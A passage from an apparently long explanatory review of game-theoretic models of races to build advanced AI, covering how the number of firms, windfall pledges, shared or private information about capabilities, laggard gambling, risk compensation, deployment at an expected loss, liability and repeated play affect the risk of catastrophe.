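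Dziuda gave the same reason to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. Like the case for racing at a loss in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, this argument depends on somebody else finishing the race anyway. If the other firms would give up once one left, leaving would be the better choice.

Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms in this position may have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a common rule would free them from having to keep up with their rivals. He thinks this could help explain why the heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in the race.

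More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on danger reverses at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make a race between few firms safer, because the firms can spend more on safety as well as speed.

In the small race above, extra resources lower the danger with two firms and raise it with five because the firms are impatient. With two firms, each expects to gain, so it hurries to bring the technology sooner. With ten times the resources, the wait would be short anyway, so both firms can take more care, and the danger falls from 24% to 21%. With five firms, each expects to lose, so it has a reason to delay the technology. With ten times the resources, the technology will come soon whatever one firm does, so that reason weakens and the danger rises from 27% to 28%. A cap on computing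 power could therefore make a race between two firms more dangerous and a race among five slightly safer.

### Sharing the prize

Rivals cut safety because winning is worth so much more than losing. A windfall clause, a promise by AI developers to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes, would narrow that gap. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

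The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Firms may care less for the good causes than for their own profits, so the model includes a donation enmity, d, which runs from 0 (a donation is as good as keeping the money) to 1 (a donation is as bad as a disaster). A safe win is then worth 1 − τd, and the gap between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. Only the ratio of the two affects how much safety a firm gives up, so the firms behave as if their enmity were

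e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If d is 1, the pledge changes nothing. If d is 0, pledging half the prize halves the enmity.

The five teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 face an 80% chance of disaster. They would choose complete safety if their enmity, e, fell to 0.2. When d = 0.5, pledging 89% of the prize lowers it that far. The pledge cuts the value of a win from 1 to 0.56 but raises each team's expected payoff from 0.04 to 0.47, because disaster no longer destroys the prize.

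Bova and colleagues' own example uses the version of the race in which all firms learn each other's capabilities. With two firms, µ = 2 and e = 0.5, the risk of disaster without a pledge is 23% and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. If both pledge everything, there is no disaster and each gets 1 − d, so both gain if d is below about 0.42. This limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous, because firms then expect a lower payoff without a pledge.

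The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to bind itself alone. Bova and colleagues also show that firms that learn midway who is ahead would usually still prefer the pledge to no pledge. The pledge is harder to enforce after the race, when the winner has the money and no longer needs its rivals to show restraint. They concede that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They respond that firms have much to gain from finding a credible way to commit themselves, but that argument doesn't provide one.

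A smaller prize also slows the race in a very different model. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three AI laboratories choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their systems more capable, while safety work stays fixed at 5%. When the prize makes up half of everything the laboratories stand to gain, they use 50% on capability and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the prize makes up only a quarter, they use 8% and the risk falls to 49%. The direction of the change is more informative than its size, because the 75% is an assumption from a forecasting group's scenario and Gan chose the decisiveness of the contest so that the laboratories would use 50%.

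### When any rival can cause the disaster

If the danger in the race of Armstrong and colleagues depends on the least careful team instead of the winner, a team that cuts its safety also risks losing what it would have received from a rival's safe win. In the safest equilibrium, each team's safety is s = µ(1 − e + e/n)/e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (e = 1), this equals the original race's µ/(en), because a rival's win is worth nothing to a team in either case. But with five teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 0.

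This rule also allows far worse equilibria, since a careful team no longer protects anyone if another team is reckless. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies such a race. His historical example is the fear among wartime physicists that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Each player chooses how powerful to make its technology. More power improves its chance of winning, but a catastrophe follows if the most powerful version exceeds an unknown limit.

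Any player can become as reckless as the most reckless player without adding danger, so in equilibrium all players are equally reckless, even if some care much less about winning than others. The player who values victory most determines how low that common level can be. There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible, though Polborn cites an argument that players would naturally settle on the safest equilibrium.

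If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as victory is good and the contest is very decisive, the safest equilibrium between two players still carries a 42% risk. Adding rivals lowers the risk, because a small increase in power is less likely to beat four rivals than one, while a player does not survive a catastrophe however many rivals it has. Polborn's formula gives 32% for five players, but it only ensures that no player gains from becoming slightly more reckless. At 32%, a player could still gain from a larger increase in recklessness. Taking such increases into account raises the figure to 38%, which is still lower than the risk with two players.

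Polborn also co-wrote the paper in which more firms mean more danger. Both results can hold because the papers model different races. In his own paper, safety does not come out of the players' budgets, and the most reckless player determines the danger. In the later paper, a fixed pool of resources is divided among firms racing to be first. Anyone who advises merging projects, or encouraging more of them, therefore has to judge where the danger comes from and how much a small lead is worth.

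Gan also lets any laboratory cause the catastrophe, and separates two reasons for racing. One is the contest for the prize. The other is that a laboratory's speed endangers everybody's stake, while it counts only its own. Gan expresses both through the cut in danger that a laboratory demands before it accepts one more month of delay. He measures danger by adding up the monthly chances of catastrophe over the whole race. If the laboratories decided together, they would accept a month's delay that cut this sum by r, the monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory demands

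Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total stakes. With three laboratories, this comes to 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.25 if they decided together.

A common limit on capability work would lower the risk of disaster from 75% to 6%. Removing only the contest would lower it to 12%, and keeping the contest but making each laboratory count all the danger it adds would lower it to 33%. The contest and the disregard for danger reinforce each other, because a laboratory that ignores most of the danger also gives more weight to every advantage of speed. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for less than half of the difference in risk between racing and a common limit, averaged over which of the two is removed first.

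Raising every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only to 54%, because the laboratories respond by spending 75% on capability instead of 50%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, would not slow the race, since it lets each company set its own speed.

One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one laboratory slows to the level the group would have chosen, its two rivals cut their capability work from 50% to 35% and the risk of disaster falls to 57%. UChicago Harris reports that competitors should slow down when one firm convincingly promises to be careful. In Gan's model, competitors slow down if the firm's restraint is large, but they can speed up if the restraint is small and the prize is small enough.

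### Unequal rivals and choices made only once

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity and the same prospects, so in equilibrium no team expects its rivals to be more careful than itself. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a LessWrong post, gives a rule that also covers unequal players. Suppose a cut in safety lowers a player's chance of a safe result by 5% of its current value and raises its chance of winning by 10%. The first change is half the second, so the cut benefits the player only if a rival's win would deprive it of more than half of the expected value of winning.

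How much a player loses if its rival wins depends on the rival's safety as well as on enmity. Suppose a player values its own safe win at 1, the rival's safe win at 0.6 and a disaster at 0. If the player has a 50% chance of a safe result and the rival has a 90% chance, a win by the rival is worth 0.54 to the player and a win of its own is worth only 0.5. The player should then put more into safety, even if that slows it down.

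A reckless rival gives a player reason to cut safety, even if the player doesn't care who wins as long as the result is safe. In one of the post's examples, as the player cuts safety, its chance of winning rises steadily and its chance of a safe result falls steadily, until it is as reckless as its rival and wins half the time. The answer, corrected in the comments, is that the player should cut safety until it has a one-in-four chance of winning.

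The players in these models choose only once, so, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*, they cannot watch each other and coordinate over time. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that keep advancing a technology until they stop for good, and each firm immediately sees when the other stops. Once the danger outweighs the profit from pulling ahead, a firm that stops can count on its rival to stop too, so neither advances the technology further. If the firms learn of each other's stops too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes.

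## What rivals know about each other's strength

The risks given so far for the race of Armstrong and colleagues apply when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for private information, where each team knows only its own capability, and for public information, where every team knows everyone's. The three cases differ only in what teams know about capability, since in all of them the teams know how dangerous it is to skip precautions. The researchers were surprised to find that the risk of disaster is usually higher when teams know more.

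### Teams that know only their own strength

A weak team that knows it is weak has little reason to be careful, because its carelessness matters only if it wins, and it will probably lose. A strong team expects to win, so it has more to protect. Teams therefore take more care the more capable they are, and in this race the relationship is linear.

To find the slope with two teams, suppose each team's safety is a fixed fraction q of its capability. A team with capability x then has safety qx and scores (1 − q)x. If it cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, it overtakes a rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − q) higher than its own. Capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, so the chance that this decides the race is ε/((1 − q)µ). Overtaking a rival of almost the same capability, and so almost the same safety, gains the team e × qx, where e is the enmity. The cut also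 costs the team ε if it would have won anyway, which has probability x/µ. Gain and loss are equal when

eqx/((1 − q)µ) = x/µ, so q = 1/(1 + e).

The same reasoning for n teams gives

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams and e = 1, a team of capability 1.5 chooses a safety of 0.75, and a team of capability 0.2 chooses 0.1.

### Teams that know everyone's strength

With public information, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second-best team, ∆. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − ∆, and a win is then worth s − ∆ to it. If it stays behind, the leader's win is worth (1 − e)s to it. It stays behind as long as

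s − ∆ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ ∆/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = ∆/e, up to a maximum of 1. It can't take more care, because the second team keeps its score just below the leader's and would win if the leader slowed down further.

With public information, a leader of capability 1.5, again with e = 1, chooses a safety level of only 0.3 if its rival has capability 1.2, and complete safety if the rival has capability 0.2. With private information, it would choose 0.75 in both cases. Public information thus makes a leader more careful when its rival is far behind and much more reckless when its rival is close.

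### When secrecy is safer, and when it isn't

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| Two teams | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| e = 0.1, µ = 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 19% |

In the top row, the private figure is exactly 1/3 because the winner's capability averages 4/3, which gives an average safety of 2/3. The public figure is 5/12 because average safety is only 7/12. The lead averages 2/3, and safety would too if it were not capped at 1 when the lead is larger than that.

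When capability matters more, both risks fall, but the risk under private information falls by a much larger proportion. The public risk is 1.25 times the private risk at µ = 2 and about seven times at µ = 10. Under private information, a disaster requires a weak winner, which means every team must be weak. At µ = 10, the chance that both teams have a capability below 2, where they start cutting safety, is 4%. Under public information, two strong teams are just as dangerous as two weak ones if their capabilities are close, and the chance that they are within 1 of each other is 19%.

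In the lower two rows, public information is safer. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the winner's average capability is 1/3, which gives an average safety of 2/9 under private information. The average lead is 1/6, which gives an average safety of 1/3 under public information. Under the formulas, public information is safer whenever µ is below e and e is below 1, for any number of teams.

Low enmity does less to make a race safer when teams don't know each other's capabilities. A team with capability close to 0 almost never wins, so it gives up almost nothing by cutting its safety to 0, which leaves it with a score of about 0. A team that chose a safety level above its own capability would score below 0 and lose even to that team. So with capability capped at µ = 0.5, no team's safety exceeds 0.5, however little the teams mind losing. When teams do know each other's capabilities, a trailing team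 that hardly minds losing has no wish to overtake, and the leader, knowing this, can keep its own safety high.

This race is always safest when no team knows how strong any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to be reckless, and without this knowledge no team has that reason.

Private information also changes the effect of adding teams. With e = 0.5, each of five teams chooses a safety of x/3, compared with x/1.5 in a race between two. But the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. When µ is 2, the reduced safety matters more, and the chance of disaster rises from 19% with two teams to 44% with five. When µ is 5, the stronger winner matters more, and the chance falls from 3% to 1.3%. The two effects cancel at a µ of about 3.8. Armstrong and colleagues see little practical use in this, because anyone splitting up a project would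 have to ensure that the new teams did not remember each other's capabilities. With public information, additional teams always raise the risk, because they bring the two best teams closer in capability.

### When the better team can lose

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* traces such races to the bottom to a sudden jump in the payoffs. If the higher score always wins, a team that is slightly behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory with an arbitrarily small cut in safety. That cut can add so little danger that even a small gain from winning outweighs it. Uncertainty about a rival's strength smooths the jump because a team can't tell how large a cut it needs, and luck should smooth it too.

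Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put luck into the race between two teams, which in their account are states building a dangerous military technology. If the teams' scores are a and b, the team with score a wins with probability

exp(ma)/(exp(ma) + exp(mb)).

This is a logistic contest function, the same kind Roussel and colleagues used for their two states. The decisiveness m is 1/σ in their notation. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins 60% of the time at m = 4, 67% at m = 7 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins, and the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues studied.

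How decisive a real race would be depends on the technology. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier draft of the same work, Emery, Park and Trager expect decisiveness to be low if researchers do not know which ideas will lead to advanced AI. They expect it to be high if developers can get there by running known methods on more computing power, because the developer with the most resources can then be fairly sure of winning.

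The effect of luck is clearest when two equally capable teams know they are equal. When their scores are level, a cut of ε in safety raises a team's chance of winning by mε/4, which is worth mε/4 × es. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, because the team would have won half the time anyway. Setting these equal gives s = 2/(me). With e = 0.9, the teams take every precaution when m is below 2.2, and choose a safety of 0.56 at m = 4, 0.32 at m = 7 and 0.11 at m = 20. They drop every precaution only in the limit of infinite m, as they do in the earlier model.

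Public information still has opposite effects on the chance of disaster, depending on the gap it reveals between the teams. At m = 4 and e = 0.9, the chance of disaster is 44% if the teams learn that they are equal. If they learn that one is 0.9 ahead, the leader takes complete care and wins 78% of the time. The trailing team chooses a safety of only 0.42, but it seldom wins, so the chance of disaster is about 13%.

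Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is riskier than private information only when m is high, meaning that the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information becomes riskier at m = 6. The private and public figures below for m = 4 and m = 7 come from the 2022 draft, and the others are calculated from the two models' formulas.

| Decisiveness | No information | Private | Public |
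|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| m = 7 | 7% | 45% | 47% |
| No limit | 20% | 49% | 49% |

On this account, openness is hazardous because the higher score is assumed always to win. Once luck also affects who wins, teams that know they are close gain much less from a small cut in safety and quickly become more careful. Teams that cannot see each other's strength never learn that one of them is too far behind to win, so they go on taking risks.

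The private figures for m = 4 and m = 7 are too high, however. The formula behind them adds luck to a rival's capability before calculating how much safety that rival chooses, whereas the logistic function applies luck to the final scores. Strong teams use part of their advantage for safety, which leaves the scores closer together than the capabilities and gives luck more influence. Solving the private case numerically with the logistic function gives a chance of disaster of about 23% at m = 4 and 39% at m = 7. Both are lower than the public figures, so in this example secrecy is safer at m = 4 as well.

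Even after that correction, the revision is right that luck makes races safer and stops rivals who know they are equally capable from abandoning all precautions. But its claim that openness is better than secrecy in less decisive races loses its main example. The older model already contains a stronger argument for openness. In that model, openness helps when rivals do not much mind losing and their capabilities differ little compared with what they can gain by cutting safety.

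Research on contests in general gives no reason to expect a single answer. According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026; title shortened), an organiser who wants contestants to work as hard as possible should tell them everything in some contests and nothing in others, depending on how the rivals' efforts interact.

### When the loser's carelessness counts too

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A losing state may still run dangerous tests. Their model weights the winner's safety by γ and the loser's by 1 − γ, with γ between 0.5 and 1, so the chance of a safe result is the weighted average of the two.

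If neither team knows any capabilities, counting the loser's safety as well as the winner's multiplies the safety they would otherwise choose by 1 − e(1 − γ), before safety is capped at 1. Here e is the enmity between the teams and γ is the weight given to the winner's safety. Two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, in a race that the higher score always wins, take complete care when only the winner's safety counts. If both teams' safety counts equally, each chooses a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 50%. This is because a winning team's carelessness now adds only half as much to the risk of disaster, and a losing team's carelessness endangers only its rival's victory, which is worth nothing to it at full enmity.

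This seems to conflict with the race in which the least careful team determines the danger, where spreading the responsibility made the teams more careful. The results differ because the two teams' choices combine differently. When the least careful team determines the danger, a team that becomes more reckless than its rival bears the full effect of its cut in safety if it wins, whereas when the danger depends on an average, the rival's caution offsets part of that cut. If two teams do not know their strength, the safest equilibrium when the least careful team determines the danger has exactly twice the safety of a race with equal weights, unless safety reaches its maximum in either race.

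Simulations with public information also show more danger as the loser's weight grows. In these simulations, the loser tends to be the weaker team, which has usually cut more safety in the hope of catching up. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should pay more attention to highly capable teams, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader, because these teams then have a reason to leave safety to others. They also warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

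### What past races can show

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with four episodes from the Cold War. One is their example of a state that takes risks because it wrongly thinks it is behind. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's production of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Another episode is their example of rivals who learn that they are close. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project.

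Racing is less intense in the other two cases. Most states without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind and have accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of racing. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979, and no rival started its own programme in response.

These cases fit the theory only loosely. They show whether states raced and how fast they built, but the theory is about how much safety racing states give up. The missile case also involved a bluff, and a state that hears false claims is in a different position from one that hears nothing. States had other reasons to stay out of a nuclear race, including the threat of retaliation and the technology transfers that came with the treaty.

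The atomic bomb is their example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. It then spent heavily and tested the bomb, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so the harm from losing rose along with decisiveness. Teller's colleagues had also calculated before the test that ignition was improbable.

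Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that exaggerated talk of rapid and certain progress can make a race more dangerous, because a state cuts safety more when it believes the race is more decisive. This warning follows from the model and does not depend on these cases.

### Whether a team would want to open up

Both models treat what teams know about each other as fixed, although real teams can publish their results, hide them or spy on each other. In the race with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, even a strong team would rather keep everyone's capabilities private. A team of capability 1.8 has an expected payoff of 0.81 under private information and 0.65 under public information, because with public information it must cut its safety whenever its rival is close in capability. A team of capability 1 or less expects the same payoff either way. So none of these teams would have a reason to support a rule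 that made everyone disclose their capabilities, and the rule would also raise the risk of disaster.

That result comes from models in which each team chooses once. These models leave out a drawback of secrecy that arises when firms can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can react.

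## When players can wait, catch up or move first

Firms in some models of patent races can wait to see whether they catch up, unlike a team that chooses only once. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), models two firms working towards an invention a fixed number of steps away. In each period, a firm can quit, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. It learns what its rival did only after the period ends.

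Firms that are level and near the end take two steps at a time. A firm one step behind sometimes speeds up to draw level and sometimes quits. A firm two or more steps behind always quits, because even if it took two steps while the leader took one, it would still be at least one step behind, where its expected profit is zero. The leader then finishes at the cheapest pace. Harris and Vickers found a milder version of this in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows.

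In a patent race, a discouraged laggard quits because research costs money and it can't work fast enough to get ahead. Quitting would be good news in a race with a shared risk of disaster, because a leader without a rival has little reason to hurry. But a laggard that can take a shortcut on safety could try to get ahead that way instead of quitting.

### The laggard's gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the laggard that option. Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and at the end of every period it has a fixed chance of rising by one level. At level 3, the technology is safe and always works. Before that, a state can wait without penalty or deploy what it has. A state at level 2 can deploy either the strongest version it can build or a weaker version that it understands better.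 A state at level 1 has only one version, which is as dangerous as the strongest version at level 2.

An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing, in which case the race continues. If both states deploy, the one with the stronger version goes first, and the order is random if the versions are equal. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity. If there is a disaster, both get −1.

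The following numbers are invented but obey these rules. Each state has a 10% chance per period of moving up a level.

| One attempt | Wins | Causes a disaster | Achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, strongest version | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Level 2, safer version | 9.5% | 0.5% | 90% |
| Level 1, only version | 5% | 5% | 90% |

Solving the race for several values of enmity gives these chances that it ends in disaster:

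| Enmity | One state at level 2, one at level 1 | Both at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.4 | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 15.8% | 2.8% |

At an enmity of 0.05, both states wait for the safe technology. At 0.15, the leader waits while it is ahead, but both states deploy the safer version if the laggard catches up. At 0.4, the leader deploys the safer version immediately, while the laggard still waits. The laggard starts to gamble when enmity passes about 0.58.

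At 0.8, gambling raises the laggard's expected payoff only slightly, from −0.69 if it always waits to −0.64, but lowers the leader's from −0.14 to −0.35. If the laggard catches up, it stops gambling, because the safer version at level 2 gives it almost twice the chance of winning with a tenth of the danger. The close race is therefore safer than the uneven one in the bottom row.

The dangerous laggard is a hostile one that is close enough to have a real chance of winning. If its attempts had only a 1% chance of winning and a 5% chance of causing a disaster, it would wait even at an enmity of 0.8. Stafford and colleagues expect that Britain would not trade safety for speed to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might. They also find that a leader facing a dangerous laggard sometimes takes more risk itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

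This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' race with public information, where a leader is most reckless when its rival is close. In that race, the higher score always wins, so a distant laggard has no chance however reckless it is. In Stafford and colleagues' race, a laggard can win in any period with a lucky attempt. Catching up also means learning to use the technology more safely, whereas a more capable team in the older model gains only speed. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that how their race ends is crucial. If a laggard dropped out once it was far enough behind, they would expect the most corner-cutting when it was close to dropping out.

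They proved their result on close and uneven races for a limited range of values, and their calculations suggest it holds more widely. It also holds if the disaster harms only the state that caused it, or if there are more than two states. With three states, a race with two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie or a race with a single leader.

An outsider facing a hostile, capable laggard could therefore reduce the danger either by helping it catch up or by helping the leader pull further ahead. But helping a weak laggard may only make it strong enough to gamble. Stafford and colleagues think that reducing enmity may work better than adjusting the gap, and in their model less enmity never raises the risk. (Players who fell behind also took more risks in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, although the risk there was private.)

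### How a safer technology can make the race more dangerous

Suppose both states are at level 2 and researchers make the strongest version safer, leaving a 0.5% chance of disaster at each attempt. The attempts that no longer cause a disaster succeed instead, and nothing else about the technology changes. The table shows the chance that the whole race ends in disaster.

| Danger of one attempt with the strongest version | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.8 |
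|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3% | 2.8% | 12.9% |
| 2% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 0.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

At an enmity of 0.8, reducing the danger of an attempt from 5% to 3% makes a disaster more than four times as likely. Both states prefer the safer version when the danger is 5%, but at 3% the strongest version is safe enough to be worth its better chance of winning. Both switch to it, although it is still six times as dangerous as the version they were using. This reaction, called risk compensation, leaves both worse off, with an expected payoff of −0.48 instead of −0.42. The research reduces the overall risk only if it gets the danger of an attempt below about 0.64%.

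The same improvement does no harm at an enmity of 0.4, because the states stay with the safer version. But reducing the strongest version's risk further, from 3% to 2%, triples the overall risk at that enmity, while at 0.8 it lowers the overall risk by a third. Very hostile states already use the strongest version, so making it safer can only help. Stafford and colleagues therefore conclude that safety research is more likely to backfire when enmity is low.

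In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. The laggard deploys if the danger of an attempt is below about 17% and waits if it is higher. Above about 20%, the leader waits too. The paper's rules imply that the chance of the race ending in disaster falls from 18% to 9% at the point where the laggard starts waiting, and from about 10% to 4% where the leader does.

These figures assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available. Stafford and colleagues always make this assumption, because they want to show what can go wrong even in the best case. In their example, however, two states at level 2 can also get stuck in an equilibrium where both deploy the strongest version, at every level of danger the model allows. A state that switched to the safer version alone would only let its rival go first. If the states were in that equilibrium, making the strongest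 version safer would always reduce the risk. Risk compensation requires that the danger was holding the players back to begin with. (The small example above avoids this problem, since each of its figures comes from the only equilibrium in which both states follow the same rule and neither randomises.)

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes keep safety findings to themselves until they add up to a large improvement. They also suggest working on the less powerful version, so that states have a better alternative to the most dangerous one.

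### Deploying at an expected loss

In ordinary investment, a firm that is unsure whether a project will work has a reason to wait. If a rival goes first and fails, the firm that waited still has its money. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026), David Tan argues that a shared disaster removes this reason, because a rival's failure ruins a player that waits just as its own failure would.

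In his model, the first player to deploy pays a cost I. The technology is safe with probability π, and is then worth V, of which the second player gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels out when a player compares the two positions.

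Suppose I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 100 and S = 0, so that the winner takes everything. If V is 25, the first player expects 20 − 20 − 10 = −10 and the second expects −20, while both would get 0 if nobody deployed. Being first is better than being second when V is above I/π = 12.5, but it is better than nobody deploying only when V is above 37.5. Between these values, players race to deploy even though the first to do so expects a loss. If D doubles to 200, the upper limit rises to 62.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5.

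Yet at V = 25, a player who was sure that its rival would never deploy would hold back, because 0 is better than −10. At that point the two players are in a stag hunt, and they race only because of what they expect to happen later. If V keeps growing, it will eventually pass 37.5, and deploying will then be better than holding back, even without a rival. Each player would want to deploy just before then to be first. Its rival, foreseeing this, would want to deploy slightly earlier, and repeating this reasoning moves the date back to when V was 12.5. If V stopped growing at 30, this reasoning would have no starting point, and two players who trusted each other could wait forever.

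Tan compares the payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the best time to deploy for later research. In his model, safety can improve as the players wait, but they never weigh that improvement against the risk of coming second. He assumes that the rival is speeding up, and sees this as what separates his model from that of Abraham and colleagues, whose players decide whether to race before the race has started.

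His comparison with nuclear weapons also depends on what happens to a player who waits. He assumes that a state in a nuclear standoff is safe if it doesn't strike, as long as its enemy fears retaliation, so waiting is worth 0. A first strike is then worthwhile only above the higher limit, 37.5 in the example. A more destructive war raises that limit and so deters a strike, because the state can avoid the war by waiting.

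Tan concludes that a small disaster, often called a warning shot, would not stop the race by itself. Players might come to expect more harm from a full catastrophe, but that harm, D, has no effect on when they deploy. They might also lower their estimate of π, the probability that the technology is safe, which does affect when they deploy. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the value at which they deploy rises from 12.5 to 20, because the prize has become less certain.

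The effect can also go the other way. If a player thinks its own version has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, it has an extra reason to go first, equal to 5% of D. It deploys once V reaches 6.25 if D is 100, and at any value of V if D is 200. A warning shot that makes catastrophe look worse would then speed up the race. But under the same formula, a player that thinks its rival's version is safer waits longer. With the two percentages swapped and D at 100, it would wait until V reached 20.

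### Liability and a shared prize

Tan thinks a warning shot might still work indirectly if it led governments to change the payoffs. One change he proposes is a private liability, which doesn't cancel out because only the player who deployed an unsafe system has to pay it. A liability of 2D, or 200 in the example, raises the value at which players deploy from 12.5 to 62.5. At that point, the technology's expected benefit covers its cost and the expected harm to both players.

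The player who deploys at 62.5 still expects to lose 20 once it counts the liability. It deploys anyway because it would also lose 20 by coming second. So the liability delays deployment until it is worthwhile for the two players together, but it doesn't stop them from deploying at a loss.

No court could collect after a catastrophe, so Tan wants players to pay a deposit in advance. He admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global disaster, and recommends liability mainly for disasters that people would survive. But a smaller deposit might be enough if a player always lost it for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Tan describes the deposit this way, but his formula charges it only when the system is unsafe. The certain loss of 40 would delay a player as long as a 20% chance of losing 200.

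The other change is to share the prize. If the second player gets 25% of it, the range in which players deploy at a loss moves up to between 25 and 50. It disappears when the share reaches

(1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D),

which is 40% in the example. Players then deploy only when V reaches 62.5, where both break even. Sharing the prize therefore removes the expected loss as well as the hurry, which liability does not. But the share it takes is large, and approaches half as the danger grows. If D is 1,000, it is about 49%. Racing at a loss thus doesn't require that the winner take everything. When the possible disaster is very large, it can happen whenever the winner gets noticeably more than the loser.

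The laggard's gamble depends more on a large gap between winning and losing than risk compensation does. Risk compensation appears at an enmity of 0.4 as well as 0.8. In the example based on the rules of Stafford and colleagues, the laggard stops gambling once enmity falls below about 0.58, when the loser is still much worse off than the winner. Tan expects a similar gamble if players can monitor each other perfectly. A leader that knows its rival is far from being able to deploy can wait until deployment is worthwhile, but a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

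The claim that the size of the danger has no effect on the race depends least on how the players divide the prize. It fails wherever one player's restraint can help prevent the disaster, as it can between the two firms of Fudenberg and Koh. In one of their examples, the prize grows at rate β with a firm's own capability, and γ measures how strongly a lead increases its share. The hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time if none has happened yet, starts at λ and grows at rate κ. The firms stop no later than time

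ln((β + γ/2)/λ)/κ.

With β = 0.3, λ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, this limit is 1.0 if the firms always split the prize equally (γ = 0), 3.5 if γ = 1 and 6.1 if γ = 4, so a more unequal contest lasts longer. If the starting hazard rate doubles to 0.4, the limit falls by about 1.7 in both unequal contests, and the firms that split the prize equally stop at once. A firm that stops can never restart, so neither firm can hold the other back by threatening to resume the race.

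## Repeated play and the threat of renewed racing

If players can resume racing at any time, each can respond to a rival's racing by racing too. This threat may keep both from racing. Game theorists usually study such threats in repeated games, where the same players face the same choice round after round.

### Trigger strategies

Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. If they played once, both would race and get 1. In the repeated game, each can follow a trigger strategy, holding back until the other player races and then racing in every later round.

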